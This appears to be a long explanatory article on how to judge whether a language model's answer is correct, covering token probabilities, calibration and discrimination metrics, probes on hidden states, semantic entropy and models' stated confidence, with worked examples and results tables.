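# Output confidence and reasoning monitoring as measures of whether a language model's answer is right

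## What does it mean to measure how reliable one answer is?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models, and people ask them about medicine, law, mathematics and many other subjects. Some of their answers are wrong but usually read as smoothly as the correct ones. A confidence score is any number meant to estimate how likely a given answer is to be correct.

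There are two main ways to measure how reliable an answer is. An output-level measure uses only what the model emits: the probabilities of the words in its answer, the spread of answers when someone asks the same question several times, or a figure the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. Process monitoring examines the reasoning that leads to the answer, either as written text or in the numbers inside the model. Developers publish little of either. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no check on whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They argue that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them signals when it is wrong.

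### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. The list that the model holds at one layer for one token is a hidden state. Each layer adds something to it, as Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write out:

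$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term does further work on the current one. After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the hidden state (LN, below) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

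$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

For the Australian sentence, the model might give 0.80 to "Canberra" and 0.15 to "Sydney", with the remainder spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Each of these numbers is a token probability. The program can then pick the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Sydney" would come up about 15 times in 100. A setting called the temperature makes the distribution flatter or sharper before the draw. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

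A language model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next because its answers are sampled. A token probability is the probability of the next piece of text, and it reflects truth only indirectly. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both good answers to a question about the first president, but the probability is split between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* to explain why they got well-calibrated probabilities when the model chose among lettered options and would not have expected them without those options.

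Many current systems, called reasoning models, write at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as having become mainstream since January 2025. The text they write before the answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It consists of ordinary tokens, which the model produces as described above, and some models use special markers to separate it from the answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) represents a full response as a triple $(r, a, c)$, where $r$ is the trace, $a$ is the answer and $c$ is a stated confidence between 0 and 1, included when the prompt asks for it. The trace may run to thousands of tokens, which can be measured before the model gives an answer.

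### What a probe is

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. Lombardo and colleagues trace the idea to Alain and Bengio, who attached simple linear readouts to the intermediate layers of neural networks to find out what information was there. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on many questions with known answers, marks each response right or wrong, and saves the hidden states from chosen layers and tokens. The simplest probe then computes

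$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the saved hidden state, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and $b$ so that right answers get high scores and wrong ones low scores. The language model itself stays as it was. The test uses questions that played no part in the training.

That last condition is easy to break. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) reports having broken it in an earlier paper on the same model. Each source item had supplied several rows of data, and a random split put rows from the same item on both sides, which inflated the results. Splitting by question fixes this. Kirin also made a subtler mistake on a set of school mathematics problems, cutting off the text wherever the correct number first appeared so that the probe could not simply read it. The same number decided whether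 an answer counted as right, so the position of the cut carried information about the label.

Even a clean result means only that an outside instrument can read the information. Kirin states explicitly that the probe results do not show that the model uses it.

### What is read, and when

Methods for measuring the reliability of an answer differ in whether they use the model's output or its internals, and in whether they are applied during the reasoning or after the answer. Either source can be used at either time, though people in this field tend to conflate the two distinctions, and it is natural to associate output with "after" and internals with "during". Token probabilities exist at every step of a trace, so anyone with access to them can follow the model's confidence as it reasons. A probe can also be applied to the hidden states of a finished answer.

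| | During the reasoning | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Output** | Token confidence along the trace; the text of the trace | Token probabilities of the answer; agreement among repeated answers; stated confidence |
| **Internals** | Probes on hidden states partway through; the computation behind a reasoning step | Probes on the hidden states of the finished answer |

Output-level measures are in the top right cell, and process monitoring covers the other cells. Measurement can also start before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers per question to measure how often it was correct.

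In Kirin's older tests, "before the answer" meant everything up to the line on which the model gives its final answer. But an audit of 1,557 answers to logic questions found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion above that line. A probe that reads up to that line may therefore be checking an answer the model has already stated, which is useful but isn't a prediction. Kirin's later tests stop after 48 tokens and drop any response that has stated an answer by then.

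### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The same few statistics measure how good a confidence score is, whatever it is computed from. Suppose there are $N$ answers. Answer $i$ has the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. A perfectly calibrated score satisfies $\Pr(y = 1 \mid s = p) = p$ for every value $p$ that it takes, so of the answers scored 0.8, 80% are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins $B_m$ with similar scores and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

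$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual statistic is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters here, so halving every score leaves the AUROC where it was. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, and like the ECE it is better when lower:

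$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose two systems score the same ten answers, seven of which are right. System A gives every answer 0.7. System B gives the seven right answers 0.95 and the three wrong ones 0.85.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.22 |

For A, all ten answers fall into one bin with 70% accuracy and 0.7 confidence, so the ECE is zero. Every comparison of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is $(7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2)/10 = 0.21$. For B, confidence is 0.05 too low on the right answers and 0.85 too high on the wrong ones, so the ECE is $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.29$. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. The Brier score is $(7 \times 0.05^2 + 3 \times 0.85^2)/10$, or about 0.22.

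A has a perfect ECE but can't help anyone pick out the three errors, because it gives every answer the same score. B has a perfect AUROC, yet a person who sees a single answer scored 0.85 and takes the number at face value will rely on an answer that is certainly wrong. B's fault is less serious because it can be repaired. Given a batch of answers already marked right or wrong, one can learn to read 0.95 as 1 and 0.85 as 0. The same repair can't help A, since changing its single value would still leave right and wrong answers with the same score.

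The Brier score reflects both properties, and it is almost the same for the two systems even though their faults are quite different. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score breaks down into calibration, resolution (how far the scores sort answers into groups with different accuracy) and uncertainty. The uncertainty is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ for both systems, since they score the same answers. System A's calibration and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score is 0.21. System B's perfect sorting subtracts the full 0.21, but its poor calibration adds 0.2185.

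One weakness of the ECE, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, is that it depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, B's two values fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.29. With five, both fall between 0.8 and 1, where mean confidence is 0.92 and accuracy is 70%, so the ECE for the same scores drops to 0.22.

Some real models behave much like System A. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with a reward for calibrated stated confidence. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise, because the model moved its answers among a few confidence values it used often without learning which answers were wrong. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a Qwen model that gave more than 0.99 confidence to 68.9% of the English questions and answered only 65.6% of those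 correctly. Rescaling with a single temperature removed most of the calibration error, but such a correction mainly lowers inflated numbers, and the paper warns against reading the low ECE as a sign of usefulness.

ECE can also mislead when used to compare models, because it depends partly on accuracy. If a model always gives confidence $q$ and is right with a lower frequency $a$, its ECE is $q - a$. Its ECE therefore falls as it gets more questions right, even though its confidence stays the same. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found this pattern across mainstream model families, with a correlation of −0.67 between calibration error and accuracy.

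### A score for one answer is a claim about a group

A single answer is either right or wrong, so nothing learned later about that answer alone could show that 0.8 was the correct score for it. A score of 0.8 means that about 80% of answers like this one are right. Whether that is true depends on which answers count as similar.

Philosophers have long known this difficulty as the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of an individual event "we must first incorporate the case in a suitable reference class" (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates the problem with a woman called Alice and her chance of dying within a year. Alice belongs to many groups, defined by age, weight and so on, and their death rates differ. A group defined by everything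 we know about her would be too small for any statistics.

An answer from a language model also belongs to many groups, and the choice of group can matter a good deal. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines answers to computer-security questions with scores between 0.7 and 0.8. The average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, which looks like excellent calibration. But only 50.0% were right when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning trace, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average scores in the two groups were almost the same, so they were far too high for the first group and considerably too low for the second, and these errors cancelled out when the groups were combined.

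*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a similar case from an audit of models that return a confidence with each decision. One model had an ECE of 0.045 across all its Portuguese test cases but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Some of the gap arises because ECE tends to be overestimated in small groups, but the audit does not attribute all of it to this.

The technical response is multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within each group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. This helps with the listed groups but cannot be extended to every group, as Hu (2024) shows in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, a paper on risk scores for people. The cases that an imperfect predictor gets wrong form a group within which it is badly calibrated, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking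 Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, apply the same argument to the questions a language model answers wrongly, and conclude that calibration is a property of a score and a set of questions together.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that there is no deep problem here, and ties the metaphysical version of the puzzle to theories on which each event has one true probability. Hu, following the philosopher Alan Hájek, holds that the puzzle arises for every theory of probability meant to guide decisions. A person judging one answer doesn't have to settle this, but they still need to know which answers a score was tested on and whether their own answer is similar.

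### Different questions, or the same question again

The choice of group affects nearly every AUROC in this field because some questions are harder than others. A score that reflects only a question's difficulty, not the answer itself, will rank answers to easy questions above answers to hard ones. Since easy questions get more right answers, the score will have a good AUROC. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated such a score on 100,000 questions with ten answers each. It had perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

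Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. For one question, nine answers are right and all ten get a score of 1. For the other, one answer is right and all ten get a score of 0. Pooling the twenty answers gives 100 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 0.9. Within either question, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The score therefore separates the question with mostly right answers from the one with mostly wrong answers, but it can't help choose among the answers to either question.

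Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the relation into a formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example it is 18 out of 100. Many studies collect just one answer per question, and then $\lambda$ is zero: their AUROC is entirely a comparison across questions, and no value of it, however high, can show that a method has picked up anything about the particular attempt.

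This matters a lot in real data. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each one by whether the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, using nothing from the solution itself. The score's AUROC was 0.873, well within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers on probes report. Bulut then rebuilt a published kind of probe that reads hidden states after only four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 over all problems together, but only 0.496, which is chance, when comparing solutions to the same problem. That test covered 22 mathematics problems and one fairly small model, and a follow-up found a weak signal within problems, most of it in three of the 22.

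Kadavath and colleagues raised this suspicion before these tests were run, remarking in a 2022 footnote that a model trained to predict its own success might only be learning how hard a question is in general. However, within-question comparisons sometimes do better than chance. On Kirin's logic questions, a probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 same-question pairs, though the corresponding test on school mathematics was inconclusive.

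Whether a score needs to compare different questions or different answers to the same question depends on its use. A score that only identifies hard questions can work well for deciding which of a thousand questions to pass to a human expert, but it doesn't help someone choose among five answers to one question. For a reader with a single answer, the question's difficulty is evidence about whether that answer is right, but it would be the same evidence for any other answer the model might have given.

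## What do token probabilities and repeated answers reveal?

The cheapest confidence scores use numbers that the model has already computed. One is the sequence probability, the product of the answer's token probabilities. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, its sequence probability is 0.72. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

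$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s_i$ is token number $i$ of the answer $s$, and $N$ is the number of tokens.

Each further token can only lower the product, so long answers tend to get low scores whatever their content. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a sequence probability of 0.36. This is half that of the two-token answer, although each of its tokens is more probable than either token in the short answer. The common correction divides the log probability by $N$ before converting it back. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.85 for the short answer and 0.95 for the long one. Perplexity, another common measure, is one divided by this mean, so it ranks answers the same way.

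Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this correction but concede that it has little theoretical justification. It can also hide an improbable token. If nineteen tokens in a twenty-token sentence have a probability of 0.99 and one, a year, has 0.3, the corrected score (the geometric mean) is 0.93, which looks safe. The uncorrected sequence probability is 0.25, which at least suggests that something in the sentence is doubtful.

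Entropy takes account of the alternatives that the model did not choose. If the possible next tokens $v$ have probabilities $p(v)$, their entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, 0.33 nats for a split of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 nats for an even split between two tokens. One can average it over the tokens of an answer, or apply the formula to complete answers, which gives the predictive entropy. Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, so in practice predictive entropy needs sampling. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a study of how mistakes by automated judges affect tests of such measures, estimates it by sampling ten responses and counting how often each one appears.

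All these scores measure how expected the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. A base model is a language model that has gone through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are typically well calibrated for the next token, but this only means that their probabilities agree with text like their training data. If that text mostly repeats a misconception, a model calibrated in this sense gives the misconception a high probability. A particular wording of a correct answer can also get a low probability, because the answer's probability is split between different phrasings.

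### The probability of the answer letter

Multiple choice removes most of the wording problem. If the prompt lists the options as (A), (B) and (C), each answer is a single token, and that token's probability can serve as the confidence score. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It was good even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

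They then replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse, because even the largest model chose this option too rarely. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare a few concrete answers. A probability of 0.8 on option B may therefore only mean that the model rates B far above A and C, which doesn't help much if the right answer may be missing from the list.

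Hardly anyone uses a base model directly. Developers go on to train it to follow instructions and to write answers that people rate highly. When Kadavath and colleagues tested models after such training on human feedback, calibration was very poor. This did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. A simple correction repaired most of the damage. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores $z_i$ of the options by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

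$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. Kadavath and colleagues used $T = 2.5$ for three sets of questions. With two options, this turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.76 and one of 0.6 into 0.54. The most probable option stays the same, so the model's answers don't change. With only two options, the order of the scores across questions also stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

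Later work found the same damage in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 0.13. Putting the question in chat format, which is how most people use these models, added another 0.03. From the base version to the chat version, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B, so one temperature is unlikely to suit both. A temperature fitted to a single model can still work well, as it did for the Qwen model on medical questions.

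Developers can also reduce overconfidence during training. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence after instruction tuning across several open models and tuning datasets. Label smoothing trains the model to give each reference token a probability slightly below 1. It lowered calibration error on MMLU and hardly affected accuracy.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

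For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then judge it in a multiple-choice question. The second prompt shows the original question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the "True" option. Because the model chooses between two letters, the probability is no longer split among different phrasings of the same answer.

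P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no solved examples. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general. Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them improved the results on short answers, but helped less with code and written solutions to mathematics problems.

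Models of all sizes were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when the answers were their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

To test directly for overconfidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer as its own earlier reply and as part of the user's message, and asked for P(True) each time. When the answer appeared as the model's own, the score was 0.16 higher on average and the ECE was 0.10 higher. This suggests that moving the answer into a user message before asking about it could reduce overconfidence without any training. Doing so lowered the ECE by 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B but barely lowered it for Qwen3 4B. Part of the improvement may come simply from lowering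 scores that were too high to begin with. P(True) was also less well calibrated after instruction tuning, with an average ECE across the six models of 0.10 for the base versions and 0.29 for the chat versions.

### Sampling again and grouping by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues deal with wording in a different way. Their measure, semantic entropy, is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping those that mean the same thing. Suppose a model that has to name the capital of France gives a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It is Paris" and 0.2 to "Lyon". The entropy over the three strings is

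$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

The first two strings make the same claim, so the distribution over meanings is 0.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Lyon:

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}$$

About half of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

In practice the method starts by sampling ten answers to the question at temperature 1. A second language model then compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes

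$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

Some companies do not release token probabilities, but one can estimate each group's probability by counting answers instead. If eight of the ten answers are Paris, the Paris group gets 0.8. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version, which needs only the text of the answers, performed about as well.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the measure on five sets of questions with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.70 for P(True). The paper also adapted the measure to longer texts by splitting 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question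 three more times. Sampling whole paragraphs again would not have worked, because a new paragraph might cover a person's family instead of their career.

The grouping step can fail. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The grouping treated these as different meanings, so the score indicated uncertainty about a correct answer.

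Semantic entropy also gives one score per question, so "Paris" and "Lyon" would both get 0.50 nats in the example. It can indicate that a question is risky, but its AUROC within a single question is always 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. A particular answer can be scored by the share of samples that agree with it, which here is 0.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Lyon.

### When agreement is calibrated

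Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether such shares are calibrated without any correction. They took the most common meaning among 50 sampled answers as the model's answer and its share of them as the confidence score. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. This was true even of very small models, whether they answered in a word or a sentence.

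Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training objective. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer for some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could predict its training text better by moving a little probability away from those top answers, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. For that to happen, the model must be able to estimate how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. They prove one step of this argument and have partial proofs of the others.

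In the experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning or on human preferences were often overconfident, and the explanation gives no reason to expect such models to be calibrated. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration was still fairly good after training on example answers, but later training on preferences damaged it. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* reports that training on examples was enough to cause overconfidence. It used different measures and questions, so both results may be right.

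The other situation is written reasoning, where a model can't predict its answer before working through the problem. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others, so its share of the repeated answers was well below its accuracy. A reader who treated a 60% share as a 60% chance of being right would have doubted many correct answers.

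### What repeated sampling costs and what it misses

The standard procedure requires generating ten extra answers per question and comparing them. If all ten differ, there are 45 pairs to compare, each in both directions. Ten is also a small sample for estimating a distribution. A model that gives Paris a probability of 0.8 will answer Paris all ten times in about 11% of such samples, and its estimated semantic entropy will then be zero.

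Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian estimate of the entropy to reduce the number of samples needed. They start with a prior over how many distinct meanings the answers to a question are likely to have, and update it after each sample. They also use the probabilities of the sampled strings, since a meaning is at least as probable as the distinct strings seen so far that express it, taken together. If the model writes "Paris" and that string has a probability of 0.72, the meaning has a probability of at least 0.72. A single sample therefore gives some information about the entropy, whereas counting meanings in one sample would always give an entropy of zero. The method can also stop early on easy questions and draw more samples on hard ones. On average, it matched the original method's AUROC with 59% of the samples.

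Taking more samples does not help detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times, the entropy is zero whether it always answers "Sydney" or always answers "Canberra". Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Their AUROC of 0.79 counts every kind of error, including the consistent ones that the method cannot detect. They conclude that confabulations made up a large share of the errors, though they tested models from 2023 and the share may be different now.

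### How the methods compare

Two large comparisons appeared in June 2026. One, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 methods on trivia questions (TriviaQA), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval). Each of five models, four of them with 4 billion parameters or fewer, answered both directly and after written reasoning. The table gives the AUROC of seven methods for the smallest Qwen model, Qwen3-1.7B.

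| Method | Trivia, direct answer | Trivia, with reasoning | Mathematics, with reasoning | Code, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Number of meaning groups | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
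| Deg | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Deg scores each pair of sampled answers for how strongly they support each other and averages the results, so partial agreement counts. Deg and a related method called EigV had the best overall rank in the direct-answer tests. But on trivia questions with direct answers, scores available from a single answer did just as well as those that need repeated sampling. Repeated sampling did better only when the model reasoned before answering.

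On mathematics, semantic entropy did much worse than a simple count of the different meanings among the answers. Both methods group answers by meaning, so the grouping probably didn't cause the gap. Semantic entropy also weights the groups by token probabilities, which may have made its results worse overall on long worked solutions. On code, no method in the table scored above 0.62, and with only 164 problems the margin of error is about 0.05 either way.

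Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only the text of a model's output. Some use the model's stated confidence, alone or combined with repeated sampling. The study tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions each from three sets of open questions and from TruthfulQA, which was used as a multiple-choice test. The sampling methods drew five answers to each question.

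| Method | AUROC, open questions | ECE, open questions | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Deg | 0.78 | 0.14 | not tested |
| Confidence spread over several candidate answers, five samples | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| T3 | not tested | not tested | 0.86 |

SteerConf prompts the model several times for an answer and a confidence, varying how much caution the prompt calls for. It then combines the average confidence with how stable the replies are. T3 has the model write an explanation for every option and then compares the explanations, so it needs a fixed list of options.

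No method was best throughout. On open questions, spreading confidence over several candidates did best on TriviaQA, while SteerConf had the best AUROC on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On CoQA, whose questions are part of a conversation, DiNCo had the best AUROC. This third method lowers the confidence in an answer if the model also has high confidence in its rivals. The ranking also varied by model. These AUROCs use one answer per question, so they only compare answers to different questions.

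Methods that check whether one sampled answer entails or contradicts another generally did better than those that measure how similar the answers are as text. Wang and Zhang suggest that two sentences can be close in general meaning and still disagree on the one date or name that matters. More samples usually improved the AUROC of methods based on repeated sampling, but had no consistent effect on those based on stated confidence.

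More sampling did not always improve calibration. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly. Its ECE was 0.01 when it stated its confidence once, but rose to 0.11 when Wang and Zhang combined five samples. They suggest that with a model this accurate, a few stray answers can pull the combined confidence below the true success rate. SteerConf did much worse on the same questions, with an ECE of 0.44, because GPT-5-mini lowered its stated confidence too far when prompted to be cautious.

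## What does a model report when it states its confidence?

Several methods in the last comparison rely on the model's stated confidence, which papers often call verbalised or verbal confidence. Anyone who can chat with a model can get it, since it adds only a few tokens to the output and requires no access to token probabilities. But a model writes "90%" by predicting tokens, as it does all its text, and this alone gives no reason to expect that 90% of the answers it labels this way are right.

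### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a number that states its confidence. The prompt in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain, 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among four options. Other prompts offer named classes, such as ten steps from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a range of probabilities.

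A prompt can also ask for the model's k best guesses with a probability for each, which is called the top-k format. These probabilities are sometimes inconsistent. If only one guess can be right and the model gives 70% to one and 40% to another, at least one of the numbers is too high. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) had models write a full distribution, listing every plausible answer with probabilities that sum to 1. On open questions the list includes "None of the above", whose probability covers every answer the model has not named. The table gives average results on two sets of open questions, one that requires combining facts and one that asks for medical diagnoses.

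| Format | GPT-4.1, AUROC | GPT-4.1, ECE | Qwen3-4B, AUROC | Qwen3-4B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Two guesses | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Full distribution | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Accuracy hardly changed. Without "None of the above", the small model's ECE rose from 0.33 to 0.50, because it had to spread all the probability over the few answers it had listed. On olympiad mathematics, however, giving a distribution instead of a single number lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest this is because a calculation usually leads to one result and leaves few rival answers to list.

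The scale on which a model states its confidence also affects how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence and repeated the training with several confidence formats. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 when the model could only write "low", "medium" or "high", 0.79 with a digit from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities in steps of 0.05. Steps of 0.01 brought no further gain.

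Most people judge a model's confidence by its wording and never ask for a number. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares how decisive the wording is with the model's internal confidence. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, changed the internal confidence but not necessarily the decisiveness of the wording, so a reader who relies on wording could miss the change.

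### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

*ConfidenceBench* contains 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that they don't end up in training data. Fifty questions each test spatial reasoning, exact calculation and the recall of particular words from well-known books. The other fifty ask about things that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put the questions to 15 models three times each, and once to a human volunteer. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the Brier score for a constant confidence score equal to the overall accuracy, like System A's in the earlier example.

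| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.09 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.07 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.17 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
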